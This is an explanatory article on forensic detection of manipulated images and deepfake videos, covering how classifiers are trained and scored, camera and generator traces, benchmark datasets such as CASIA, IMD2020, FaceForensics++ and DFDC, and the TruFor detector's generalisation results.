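# Detecting manipulated images and video: how forensic classifiers are trained and how well they generalise

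## How a forensic classifier is trained and scored

A forensic classifier, or detector, is a trained model that scores how likely it is that an image or video was altered or generated. The field is older than generative AI. Verdoliva wrote in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) that researchers had been working on it for at least fifteen years, and the US defence research agency DARPA started a large programme on media integrity in 2016. Early methods looked for places where an edit had disturbed the regular patterns a camera leaves in every photograph. Most detectors today are neural networks trained on large collections of authentic and fake pictures. They tend to do very well on fakes like those in the collection and much worse on others.

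Unaided viewers do poorly on recent images. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identified pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Other experiments got different results, probably largely because they used different pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also measured 54% accuracy, but on 120 deliberately difficult pictures that people looked at for about seven seconds each. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% accuracy across about 287,000 judgements in an online quiz. The highest of these figures is in Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI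 fakes*, which describes an experiment where people judged about five in six images correctly. Their accuracy varied with the complexity of the photo and the time they spent on it.

*Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that training people to look for the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy on faces. But a platform cannot have a trained viewer check every upload, and people are bad at knowing when to ask for help. In a face test described in ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, participants with ordinary face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance, and their confidence did not match their results.

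### Kinds of manipulation

The oldest edits change one region of a photograph. A splice pastes in part of another photograph. A copy-move edit duplicates a region within the same photograph, for example to make a crowd look larger or to cover something up. Inpainting fills a region with new content, which once meant extending the background over an unwanted object and now usually means generating new pixels. The editor often has to resize, rotate or recolour the new material to fit, and those operations also leave traces.

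A face swap puts one person's face on another person's head, usually in video, while related methods keep the face and change its expression. Research on detecting these manipulations developed separately from research on detecting edited photographs. According to *Fighting Malicious Media Data* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), face detectors typically take a cropped face and return one verdict, while detectors for edited photographs take the whole picture and also mark the altered pixels, a task called localisation.

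Full generation involves no original photograph. Until the early 2020s the main type of image generator was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish its output from real pictures. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, then became the main type. Prompt-based editors fall between editing and generation. The user supplies a photograph and a written instruction such as "make the car red", and the model starts from the photograph but regenerates the whole image, according to *Seeing the Edit* (2026). Inpainting fills a region outlined by a mask, which leaves a boundary between old and new pixels that a detector can use to locate the edit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LocateEdit-Bench* that prompt-based editors leave no such boundary because they need no mask.

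Some misleading videos involve none of this. Verdoliva cites a clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, in which simply lowering the frame rate made her seem drunk or confused.

### Traces in the pixels

A camera leaves several regular patterns in a photograph, and an edit can break any of them. One comes from manufacturing imperfections in the sensor, which make each element respond slightly too strongly or too weakly. This pattern stays the same from shot to shot, so it works as a fingerprint of the individual camera. An analyst estimates the fingerprint by averaging the noise in many photographs from that camera, then compares it region by region with the noise in the suspect picture. Where the fingerprint is missing, an edit has probably replaced the original pixels. Verdoliva notes that this method works equally well for every kind of edit, but it requires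 the camera or a supply of its pictures, and the signal is weak.

A second pattern comes from how cameras record colour. Each sensor element records only red, green or blue, and the camera fills in the two missing values from neighbouring elements. This interpolation creates periodic correlations between neighbouring pixels that depend on the camera model, so a region from another camera disrupts the pattern. Resampling a pasted object, by enlarging or rotating it, leaves a similar pattern because the software computes new pixels as weighted averages of the old ones, with weights that repeat at regular intervals.

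The third pattern comes from JPEG compression, which cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds off the strength of each wave. The rounding leaves faint steps at the block borders, which form a grid over the picture. A region pasted from another JPEG has its own grid, and if it is placed at random, the two grids have only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up. *Image Splicing Localization Using A Multi-Task Fully Convolutional Network (MFCN)* (2017) lists misaligned grids among the standard cues for splices, along with noise and colour interpolation. Saving the edited picture adds another cue, because the untouched part has now been compressed twice, while the pasted part may have lost the marks of its first compression to smoothing or resizing. As Wang and colleagues caution, double compression by itself proves little, because people also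 re-save unedited pictures.

Generated pictures have no camera behind them, but generators leave patterns too. A generator starts from a small internal image and enlarges it in stages. One way to double a row of $N$ values is to put a zero after each value and then smooth the result with a filter. If $X[k]$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the short row, the row with zeros has

$$Y[k] = X[k \bmod N], \qquad k = 0, \dots, 2N-1,$$

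so the whole spectrum appears twice, the second time among frequencies that the short row could not contain. The filter ought to remove the extra copy. In a GAN, however, training sets the filter's weights, and as *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) explains, nothing guarantees that the result blocks high frequencies. What remains is a checkerboard pattern. Designers of later GANs switched to other ways of enlarging, which dealt with the visible grid, but *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) shows that the traces were still there in the frequency spectrum.

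Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into the full-size picture. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) traces similar artifacts to this decoding step. According to *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), the artifacts typically repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels, which produces peaks in the frequency spectrum, and they appear even in an authentic photograph that has only passed through the model's encoder and decoder. Generated images also differ from photographs at the highest frequencies. In an authentic photograph, the power at frequency $\rho$ falls roughly as $\rho^{-\alpha}$ across the whole range. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds that power rises again at the highest frequencies in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models,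 which build a picture piece by piece.

Because the decoder generates every pixel, its pattern also covers parts of the picture that were not meant to change, leaving a whole-image trace. For inpainting with such a model, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) attributes 97.3% of the change in the background's spectrum to encoding and decoding, and only 1.6% to the diffusion process. A detector can therefore correctly classify an inpainted photograph as fake without responding to the inpainted region at all.

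### Training, step by step

Training starts with authentic pictures, labelled $y = 0$, and fakes, labelled $y = 1$. People once made the fakes by hand, which limited how many they could produce. CASIA v2.0, a dataset from 2013, has 5,123 forgeries that people made in Photoshop. Image generators removed that limit, and GenImage, from 2023, has 1.35 million fakes.

The network turns each picture into a single number $z$, and a fixed function squeezes that number into a score between 0 and 1, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The cross-entropy loss then measures how far the scores are from the labels over a batch of $n$ pictures:

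$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

For a fake, only the first term counts. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than unsure ones. The derivative of one picture's loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$. The training program passes this error back through the network, adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. *ForensicHub* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared detectors from several branches of the field under one recipe, made 20 passes over its training samples, with a step size that shrank from 0.0001 to 0.00001. A video detector can score frames one at a time or include a part that follows changes from frame to frame.

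The loss formula has no term for manipulation, so any cue that separates the two sets of images lowers the loss, including a shortcut such as a difference in file format.

For localisation, each training picture has a mask that labels every pixel. The network outputs a map of scores, and the loss is the same cross-entropy, averaged over pixels. Altered regions are usually small, which is a problem because a map that marks nothing is correct for 98% of the pixels when an edit covers 2% of the picture. Verdoliva describes one remedy, the focal loss, which multiplies each pixel's term by a factor that shrinks when the network already gets that pixel right. This reduces the influence of the many easy background pixels.

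Splicing and inpainting produce the mask as part of the edit, but with a prompt-based editor someone has to construct it. Wu and colleagues, whose dataset holds 231,000 edited images from four editors, used a language model to identify from the instruction which object was to change and a segmentation model to outline it. This is sensible, but the resulting mask marks only the requested change, and the editor may have redrawn the rest of the image as well. A detector that marks the whole image as altered then loses points, even though its answer is in a sense correct.

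Training also includes augmentation, in which the program randomly flips pictures, shifts their brightness and contrast, compresses them and blurs them without changing their labels. A cue that disappears under mild compression then no longer reliably lowers the loss, so the network tends to learn cues that survive. Du and colleagues used all of these operations. They also shrank most pictures to 256 by 256 pixels, a common step because networks need inputs of manageable size, but Verdoliva warns that resizing destroys the fine structure that holds many traces. Using small patches at full resolution preserves these traces but loses the view of the whole scene.

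### From scores to verdicts

A score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic pictures that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on fakes and the accuracy on authentic pictures, so that a coin toss gets 50% whatever the mix. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are fake, and the F1 score combines it with recall:

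$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For localisation, researchers compute the same quantities over pixels, along with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the area the detector marks and the area actually altered, divided by the total area the two cover. Plain accuracy overstates a localiser's performance, for the reason given above. On Wu and colleagues' images, a detector named ObjectFormer labelled 94.2% of pixels correctly, but its mean IoU was 60.0%.

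The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random authentic picture, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a high AUC can hide failure at the threshold in use. Suppose a detector scores authentic photographs between 0.01 and 0.10, and fakes from a new generator between 0.20 and 0.40. Every fake outranks every authentic picture, so the AUC is 1. But at the usual threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing, so its recall is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%. A threshold of 0.15 would separate the two groups, but to find it the operator needs labelled fakes from the new generator, and may not know that the generator exists. Similarly, if authentic photographs from a new source score 0.6 and the fakes score 0.9, the AUC is again 1, but the detector flags every authentic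 photograph.

Even a well-chosen threshold can disappoint when fakes are rare. Take 100,000 images of which 2% are fake, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Authentic | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 alarms, 1,800 (27%) are correct. The same detector has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and on a benchmark with equal numbers of fake and authentic pictures, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would leave 490 false alarms and raise the share of correct alarms to 79%. Raising recall from 90% to 100% instead would increase that share only from 27% to 29%. The false-positive rate therefore matters most for anyone screening ordinary uploads, and neither AUC nor balanced accuracy reflects how rare fakes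 are.

### What changes between training and use

The generalisation gap is the drop in a classifier's performance from test data that resemble its training data to test data that don't. This gap has long been wide. Verdoliva reports that the best methods in a 2013 competition on edited photographs reached about 94% accuracy, but that such methods sometimes fell to close to 50% on unrelated datasets. A dataset can differ from the training data in at least three ways, which affect the scores differently.

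The manipulation can change between training and testing while everything else stays the same. The detector then scores authentic pictures as before, so its false-positive rate holds while its recall falls. Du and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of diffusion images and tested them on several generators from GenImage. The detector HiFi-Net had an AUC of 1.000 both on its own test set and on images from ADM, a diffusion model similar to those in its training data. On images from Wukong, another generator, its AUC fell to 0.668. The ADM and Wukong tests both used GenImage, which has its own authentic photographs, so a new photo source alone cannot explain the difference between the two results. Wu and colleagues isolate the manipulation more cleanly by drawing all photographs from one pool, training on the output of a single editor and testing on the output of all four.

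In a source shift, the manipulation stays the same but the photographs come from elsewhere. Cameras differ in their noise and colour interpolation, so a detector fitted to one population of authentic pictures may classify authentic pictures from another as manipulated. A threshold tuned on the original photographs may then no longer give the expected false-positive rate.

The third change is sharing. Social networks routinely strip a file's metadata and often resize and recompress the picture. Verdoliva shows that even after compression at quality 90 (out of 100), or a reduction to 90% of the original size, methods that rely on JPEG traces mostly stopped finding edits they had located correctly before, while methods based on noise held up better. Detectors of generated images also differ in how well they withstand such processing. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated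 Image Detection* describes a simple detector, built on a large vision model already trained for general purposes, that withstands common low-level disturbances, which suggests that it does not depend mainly on spectral peaks. To measure the effect of sharing separately, researchers can send forgeries through a social network and score a detector on them before and after. Wang and colleagues describe a dataset that supplies such transmitted copies. Fakes collected from real circulation usually combine all three changes, so when a detector fails on them, researchers cannot tell from its score alone which change caused the failure.

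## Edited photographs: IMD2020 and the TruFor detector

For years researchers tested detectors of edited photographs on a few small collections. *IMD2020* (Novozámský, Mahdian and Saic, 2020) lists the main ones. The colour part of the Columbia set has 183 authentic pictures and 180 splices. CASIA v1.0 has 800 authentic and 921 forged pictures, each only 384 by 256 pixels. CASIA v2.0 has 7,491 authentic pictures and 5,123 Photoshop forgeries. Coverage, a set for copy-move edits, has 100 forgeries.

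### What a detector could learn from the early sets

These sets preserve different traces, so a detector can do well on one and fail on another. Columbia's pictures never went through JPEG compression in the camera, so they have no block grid to check (*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, 2021). In *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022), ADQ, a method that relies on JPEG traces, got an AUC of 0.500 on Columbia. Traces of colour interpolation are easier to find in Columbia. *Fighting Fake News* (Huh, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested a method that looks for breaks in the interpolation pattern. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.76 on Columbia but 0.18 on DSO-1 (called Carvalho in the paper), whose makers also processed the pictures after splicing them. In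 Coverage, a copied region comes from the same photograph, so its camera noise matches the rest of the picture.

CASIA v2.0 was large enough to train on, but it contains shortcuts. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) reports that every authentic picture is a JPEG or BMP file, while 60% of the forgeries are TIFF files. A rule that flags every TIFF would therefore have a recall of 60%, no false positives and a balanced accuracy of 80%, without examining the image itself. Keeping only the JPEG files leaves another shortcut. The authentic pictures use 153 different quantization tables, which set how coarsely JPEG rounds each wave pattern, but according to *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* the forgeries all use the same one. Re-saving every file at one quality gives them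 all the same final table. When *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* did this at quality 85, its detector scored lower on every measure than on the untouched JPEG files. Part of that drop is probably a loss of real evidence, because the detector measures how pictures respond to compression.

*The PS-Battles Dataset* (2018) raises another objection to CASIA. The authentic pictures in CASIA are completely untouched, which is unrealistic because ordinary pictures online often have compression marks. A detector that learns to associate any sign of processing with forgery will do well on CASIA but wrongly flag many authentic pictures elsewhere.

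### IMD2020: automatic edits and real ones

Novozámský and colleagues wanted photographs from enough different cameras to keep a network from overfitting to a few. They listed 2,322 camera models, which they believe cover most of the market, then used the camera information in files' metadata to search the photo-sharing site Flickr for each model and downloaded up to 30 photographs per model. Flickr users may have edited their pictures before posting them, so the researchers looked through all the photographs and discarded those with obvious signs of editing, which left 35,000.

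They then made the same number of forgeries automatically. For about half of these, a program picked a randomly shaped region covering 5 to 30% of the picture and copied, spliced or retouched it. The program also applied a random mix of compression, blur, noise, contrast changes and resampling to that region. For the other half, they used more advanced tools: an inpainting function from the OpenCV library, a neural inpainting network from 2018, and FaceApp, a phone app that alters faces with a GAN. FaceApp's visible changes usually stay inside the face, but the researchers noticed that the app modifies the pixels of a larger rectangle around the face.

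The separate real-life set has 2,000 manipulated photographs that strangers made and posted online. Most of the links came from PS-Battles, a collection built from a Reddit community whose members create and share edited pictures. Novozámský and colleagues also found the originals and drew the masks by hand. Later papers report 2,010 forgeries in this set but only 414 authentic pictures, presumably because many forgeries were made from the same originals.

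The automatic forgeries are better for training because there are many of them, their masks are exact, and the operation applied to each is known, so a researcher can check which edits a detector misses. But their edited regions have random shapes and positions, while a person usually edits an object for a reason and then smooths over the result. The real-life forgeries contain these deliberate, smoothed-over edits, along with the effects of any later saving, resizing and uploading, so they are a better test of how a detector would perform in use. However, there are few of them, their hand-drawn masks can miss subtle changes, and a detector's failures on them are hard to trace to a single cause.

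Novozámský and colleagues ran five existing methods on the real-life set. ManTraNet, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.748, while the four older methods, which look for specific traces, scored between 0.487 and 0.596. The methods typically missed small edits, heavily compressed pictures, and pictures with several regions edited in different ways. These results probably understate how well the older methods work, because the researchers first resized every picture to 480 by 480 pixels. Resizing disturbs the JPEG grid and the colour interpolation, the traces that three of the four older methods need.

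### Training without collected forgeries

*Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoided the shortage of forgeries by using Photoshop to produce the training data. Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool fits a mesh to a face and warps it according to 16 settings, such as nose width and the distance between the eyes. A script chose random settings and made six warped versions of each face, for a total of more than a million pictures. To test whether random warps were a good substitute for deliberate ones, the researchers also hired a professional artist to edit 50 photographs with the same tool, which took almost eight minutes per picture on average.

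The edits are hard to see. People who saw an original and an automatically warped version side by side picked out the warped one 53.5% of the time, and 71.1% of the time for the artist's more noticeable edits. The best classifier got 98.0% of the artist's pairs right. Judging single pictures is harder because it requires a threshold, and here the three versions of the classifier gave these accuracies:

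| Test pictures | 400 pixels, no augmentation | 400 pixels, augmentation | 700 pixels, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic warps | 97.0% | 93.7% | 97.1% |
| Artist's warps | 89.0% | 83.0% | 90.0% |
| Artist's warps after Facebook | 57.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |

The pixel figures give the length of the picture's shorter side, and augmentation means compression, resizing and colour changes during training. All three versions also trained on flipped and cropped pictures. Accuracy was a modest 7 to 11 points lower on an artist's warps than on random ones. Average precision for the 700-pixel version fell only from 99.8% to 97.4%, so a better threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. Uploading the pictures to Facebook lowered accuracy much more, and the version that was worst on clean files became the best.

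An experiment with images of pure noise suggests why. The researchers warped the noise with the same tool, and the part of their system that marks where pixels have moved did as well as it had on faces, with an overlap of 0.43 in both cases. Noise has no facial proportions to distort, so this part of the system must rely largely on traces of resampling, which Facebook's processing can easily damage. The classifier usually ranked warped noise above unwarped noise (average precision 82% to 93%, depending on the type of warp), but its accuracy was below 50% because its threshold was wrong for this material.

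Accuracy also fell, to 64.0%, when the artist edited another 50 photographs with Photoshop's general Liquify brush instead of the face tool. The general brush can warp anything, including hair and bodies. The system can also try to undo a warp by moving the pixels back. This brought pictures edited with the face tool closer to their originals but moved those edited with the general brush further away.

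Huh and colleagues used no forgeries in training. Digital cameras write metadata into each file, such as the camera model, the focal length and the compression settings. Two patches from one authentic photograph share all these values, while the two parts of a splice often do not. The researchers used 400,000 Flickr photographs to train a network to predict, for each of 80 kinds of metadata, whether two patches of 128 by 128 pixels had the same value. They added three predictions about whether both patches had undergone the same compression, blurring and resizing. A second, small network turns the 83 predictions into one probability that the patches come from the same photograph.

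The program cuts a suspect picture into a grid of up to 625 patches, compares every pair and looks for a group that is inconsistent with the rest. The comparison cannot show which group is the original, so the program treats the smaller one as the splice. It works even if the suspect picture has no metadata, which is essential because social networks usually remove it.

For localisation, the consistency method had an average precision of 0.91 on Columbia, 0.51 on DSO-1 and 0.48 on a set of 201 forgeries that Huh and colleagues collected from the parody news site The Onion and from Reddit. A network trained on labelled forgeries scored 0.60, 0.18 and 0.25 on the same sets. The comparison somewhat favours the consistency method, because the labelled training data came from a few small sets by a handful of artists. On Realistic Tampering, which includes many small edits and copy-moves, the consistency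 method scored 0.20. Its patches were too coarse for small splices, and metadata cannot reveal a region copied within the same photograph.

Guillaro and colleagues later tested this method as a detector for whole images. On the Columbia dataset its AUC was 0.976, but its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 50.6%, close to chance, so it would have needed a different threshold.

### How TruFor works

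TruFor combines the two approaches, since it learns about cameras from authentic photographs and about edits from forgeries. Its training has three stages.

The first stage produces a network called Noiseprint++, which turns a photograph into a noise pattern of the same size, with most of the visible scene removed. Guillaro and colleagues trained it on 24,757 authentic pictures from 1,475 camera models. During training, a program put the pictures through random combinations of resizing, compression, and brightness and contrast changes, with 512 possible editing histories in all. It then cut out patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The network had to give similar patterns to patches with the same camera model, position and editing history, and different patterns to all others. For a patch $i$, let $N_i$ be the patches that match it in all three respects, and let $s(i,j)$ be the squared distance between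 the patterns of patches $i$ and $j$. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \in N_i} e^{-s(i,j)}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-s(i,j)}}.$$

When the matching patches are close to patch $i$ and all others are far away, the fraction approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero. An earlier version, Noiseprint, learned about cameras but not editing histories, so it failed more easily on processed pictures. Position helps with copy-move edits because the copied region comes from the same camera as the rest of the picture but is in the wrong place, and its JPEG grid may be misaligned with its surroundings.

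In the second stage, the system learns to locate edits. One branch of a network processes the colour image and another processes the noise pattern. At each of four levels of detail, a module uses each branch to correct the other and merges the two. A decoder turns the merged features into an anomaly map, which gives every pixel a value $a$ between 0 and 1. This stage does need forgeries with masks. Its loss combines cross-entropy, which weights altered pixels five times as heavily as authentic ones, with a term that rewards overlap between the map and the mask.

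An anomaly map alone causes many false alarms, because a dark or very uniform area can look anomalous in an authentic photograph. The third stage therefore trains a second decoder to predict where the anomaly map is right. Its target for each pixel is

$$t = (1-g)(1-a) + g\,a,$$

where $g$ is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for an authentic one. If the map gives an authentic pixel an anomaly value of 0.9, the target is 0.1, so the decoder learns to assign low confidence to such places. The output is a confidence map.

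The same stage trains the classifier that produces the score for the whole image. It receives eight numbers: the average, maximum, minimum and mean square of the anomaly map, with each pixel weighted by its confidence, and the same four statistics of the confidence map itself. A user who sees a high score can look at the anomaly map to find the suspected edit. If the classifier labels a picture authentic, Guillaro and colleagues advise ignoring the map, since it shows only random irregularities.

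How much each input helps depends on how the picture has been processed. On 1,000 forgeries that the researchers made from web photographs, the localisation F1 was 0.974 with the noise pattern alone, 0.917 with the colour image alone, and 0.982 with both. After resizing and recompression, it was 0.649 with the noise pattern alone, 0.756 with the colour image alone, and 0.765 with both, so the noise pattern added very little on these heavily processed pictures.

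### TruFor's original results

For the second and third stages Guillaro and colleagues reused the training data of an earlier detector, CAT-Net v2. It consists of CASIA v2.0, a set of 19,423 splices called FantasticReality, the real-life part of IMD2020, and 800,000 automatic forgeries based on two photograph collections, COCO and RAISE. Each training pass sampled the five sets equally, so that the automatic forgeries did not swamp the rest. The researchers then tested TruFor on eight other sets, with a threshold of 0.5 for F1 and balanced accuracy:

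| Test set | Forgeries | Localisation F1 | Image-level AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 180 splices | 0.859 | 0.996 | 98.4% |
| DSO-1 | 100 splices | 0.930 | 0.984 | 93.0% |
| CASIA v1+ | 921 splices and copy-moves | 0.737 | 0.916 | 81.3% |
| VIPP | 69 splices and copy-moves | 0.693 | 0.820 | 76.1% |
| Coverage | 100 copy-moves | 0.600 | 0.770 | 68.0% |
| NIST16 | 160 splices and copy-moves | 0.399 | 0.760 | 66.2% |
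| CocoGlide | 512 diffusion inpaintings | 0.523 | 0.752 | 63.9% |
| OpenForensics | 2,000 GAN-made faces in photographs | 0.827 | not tested | not tested |

TruFor had the best average in the comparison, but its results ranged from almost perfect on Columbia to not much better than chance on CocoGlide. The CASIA result needs some caution because all the fakes in the test version come from one source and all the authentic pictures from another, which may make them easier to tell apart. The authentic pictures of CASIA v1.0 were replaced with pictures from another collection, Corel, because the originals also appear in v2.0, which TruFor trained on.

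Averaged over the seven sets with authentic pictures, TruFor flagged 65.6% of forgeries and 9.1% of authentic pictures, while CAT-Net v2 flagged 88.2% of forgeries and 58.4% of authentic pictures. If TruFor had used the highest value in its anomaly map as the score, it would have flagged 89.1% of authentic pictures. Most of the improvement comes from training a classifier on several statistics. A version without the confidence map already had a false-positive rate of 14.1%, although its recall was lower, at 57.5%. Even 9.1% is too high for screening ordinary uploads, because if 2% of pictures are forged, only about one in eight of the pictures TruFor flags would be forgeries.

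Sharing images on Facebook or WhatsApp reduced localisation F1 much more on DSO-1 than on CASIA. On DSO-1, F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.685 after Facebook and to 0.465 after WhatsApp. On CASIA, it fell from 0.737 to 0.716 and 0.713 respectively. CASIA's images are so small that there is little need for platforms to shrink them, which may explain part of the difference.

The table cannot show how well TruFor detects the real-life forgeries in IMD2020, because it was trained on them. *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) compares other recent detectors trained on the same data. One of them, FRD-Net, had an F1 of 0.883 on Columbia, 0.436 on IMD2020 and 0.376 on a set of in-the-wild forgeries. It did even worse on two sets that researchers had made for testing, with 0.239 on DSO-1 and 0.211 on Realistic Tampering (listed as Korus). Columbia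 seems to be unusually easy, and careful, small edits made by researchers can be as hard to detect as real forgeries from Reddit.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different training data. *IMDL-BenCo* (2024) addressed this with shared code for eight detectors and two standard sets of training and test conditions. These conditions can affect scores as much as the choice of detector does. *PUMA* (2026) lists published F1 scores for TruFor that are higher than TruFor's original scores on CASIA (0.818) and Columbia (0.885), but lower on NIST16 (0.348) and much lower on Coverage (0.457 instead of 0.600). PUMA itself, a newer localiser, scores 0.936 on Columbia, 0.679 on Coverage and 0.554 on NIST16, which remains its hardest set.

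Du and colleagues retrained TruFor and many other detectors on one mixture of face swaps, CASIA v2.0, generated images and altered documents. The retrained TruFor had an image-level AUC of 0.808 on AutoSplice, a set of generative edits, but 0.564 on the real-life part of IMD2020. On Columbia its AUC was 0.306, compared with 0.996 for the original TruFor. The retrained detector therefore usually gave authentic pictures in Columbia higher manipulation scores than splices. Two other retrained detectors of edited photographs, MVSS-Net and Mesorch, had AUCs below 0.3 on Columbia, which suggests that the shared training, rather than TruFor's design, is the cause.

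This was a harsh test for TruFor because shrinking the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels removed much of the noise pattern, and the researchers trained with one label per image instead of masks. UnivFD, a detector built on a large general-purpose vision model, did not use the same resizing. It scored 0.886 on Columbia and 0.786 on IMD2020, even though it was designed for fully generated images. The retest is therefore weaker evidence about the published TruFor than about how a method based on fine traces performs when a standard pipeline removes them.

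TruFor also generalises poorly when its training data is narrow. *GDD* (2026) retrained it on FLDCF, an existing set of manipulated satellite images. The retrained detector reached an F1 of 0.951 on test images from FLDCF but only 0.266 on GDD, a new and more varied set. Training on GDD instead raised its score on GDD to 0.795, although objects copied within the image and fully regenerated images remained difficult to detect.

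Regeneration is a problem for ordinary photographs too. *GIM*, published by Chen, Huang and colleagues in 2025, introduces a set of more than a million generative edits and points out that traditional sets such as CASIA and Coverage include no edits made with powerful generative models. TruFor depends on a contrast between the traces inside and outside the edited region. *TGIF2* (2026) finds that localisers can handle diffusion inpainting when someone pastes the new region back into the original photograph, but struggle when the model has regenerated the whole picture.

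## Swapped faces: FaceForensics++ and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

Face-swapping software usually makes a new face and pastes it into an existing video frame, which leaves a contrast between altered and untouched pixels. That should make face swaps easier to detect than a picture a model has regenerated completely. Detectors do very well on videos like those in their training data, but their scores fall on videos with different people, swapping software or compression.

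### FaceForensics++

For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 YouTube videos containing 509,914 frames. They kept only clips with an unobstructed face turned almost straight to the camera, because their manipulation methods failed or left obvious flaws on other clips. They then ran four methods on each video, producing 4,000 fakes.

Two of the methods replace the face. FaceSwap fits a 3D face model to the source person, projects it onto the target's face, blends it in and corrects the colour. DeepFakes, which spread through online forums and gave the category its name, uses two neural networks that share an encoder, which reduces any face to a compact description. Each network has its own decoder, which learns to draw one person. Passing person B's face through the shared encoder and then person A's decoder gives A's face with B's pose and expression.

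The other two methods keep the face and change its expression. Face2Face tracks the expressions in one video with a 3D model and transfers them to the person in another. NeuralTextures also transfers expressions, but changes only the area around the mouth. It draws the result using a learned texture and a network trained partly as a GAN.

Uncompressed video is rare online, so Rössler and colleagues also saved every clip with light compression, which is almost invisible, and with strong compression. Their best classifier was XceptionNet, a network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs. They retrained it on all four kinds of fake and tested it on videos it had not seen:

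| Accuracy | Uncompressed | Light compression | Strong compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, cropped to the face | 99.26% | 95.73% | 81.00% |
| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.01% | 74.78% | 70.52% |
| Hand-designed noise features | 97.63% | 70.97% | 55.98% |
| Human viewers | 68.69% | 66.57% | 58.73% |

The hand-designed features describe patterns in the fine noise, and an earlier version of this approach had won a forensics competition. Under strong compression, these features did worse than the human viewers, who were mostly computer science students. Cropping frames to the face helped a lot, probably because shrinking a whole frame to the network's input size leaves few pixels for the face.

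All of these tests used the same kinds of clips and the same compression settings as the training data. Rössler and colleagues also built a hidden benchmark from another 1,000 videos. They used the same four manipulation methods but resized and compressed the videos in undisclosed ways, then picked one difficult frame from each. The XceptionNet trained on strongly compressed video classified 70.10% of these images correctly. It detected between 81% and 96% of the fakes, depending on the method, but classified only 52.40% of the authentic images correctly, partly because an image counted as fake whenever the software failed to find a face.

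### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The people in the YouTube videos had not agreed to have their faces altered. For the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook (now Meta) paid 3,426 actors who agreed to this, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting or makeup. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) describe turning this footage into more than 100,000 fakes. Only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset.

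Most of the swaps came from the shared-encoder method, because most public deepfakes did at the time. That method needs a new model for every pair of people, so the researchers paired actors who looked alike and trained 6,683 models. They made the rest with a method that warps one face to fit another and three methods based on GANs. Each method produced a small picture of a face, which they pasted back into the full frame. They blended only a narrow band along the edge, because blending the whole face tended to produce an average of the two people.

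| | Training set | Public test set | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of fakes | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Source of the clips | Actors | Other actors | Half other actors, half internet videos |
| Added effects | None | On about 79% of clips | On about 79% of clips, including new effects |

The added effects included blur, noise, lower resolution and text moving across the picture. Only the hidden set included face filters, such as a dog mask. Competitors could check their progress on a public leaderboard but never saw the hidden clips. They submitted their code, and the organisers ran it.

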